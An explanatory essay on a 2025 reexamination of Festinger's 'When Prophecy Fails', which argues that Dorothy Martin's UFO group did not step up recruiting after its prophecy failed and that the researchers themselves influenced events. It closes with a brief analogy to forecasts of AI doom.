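For decades, psychology students learned that a failed prophecy can make believers more fervent. The idea came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who said aliens had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts. Festinger made the case a leading example of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

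In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened files from Festinger's papers to argue that the central claim of *When Prophecy Fails* is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's followers sent her messages to magazines, planned a book and worked hard to convert visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to collect her physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

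The researchers also influenced what they claimed to observe. Martin's followers treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he said he had doubts and left the house, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message that explained why the flood had not happened. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

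Studies of other groups mostly support the same conclusion. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully. He also thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study.

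The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks the focus on recruitment is a little narrow. He points out that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general after the flood didn't come. He also doubts that flaws in this one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. That seems fair, since much of the later evidence comes from laboratory experiments unrelated to Martin.

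According to Kelly's evidence, believers gave up the dated prediction, but in Gulyas's interpretation the core members kept the outlook behind it. People who expect AI to destroy humanity by a certain year might likewise keep the fear after dropping the year. In their case this could be rational, because a forecaster can misjudge how fast a technology will improve and still be right about what it will eventually do. Honest revisions would be easier to tell from excuses if forecasters said in advance what they expected to see along the way and what would persuade them that they were wrong.
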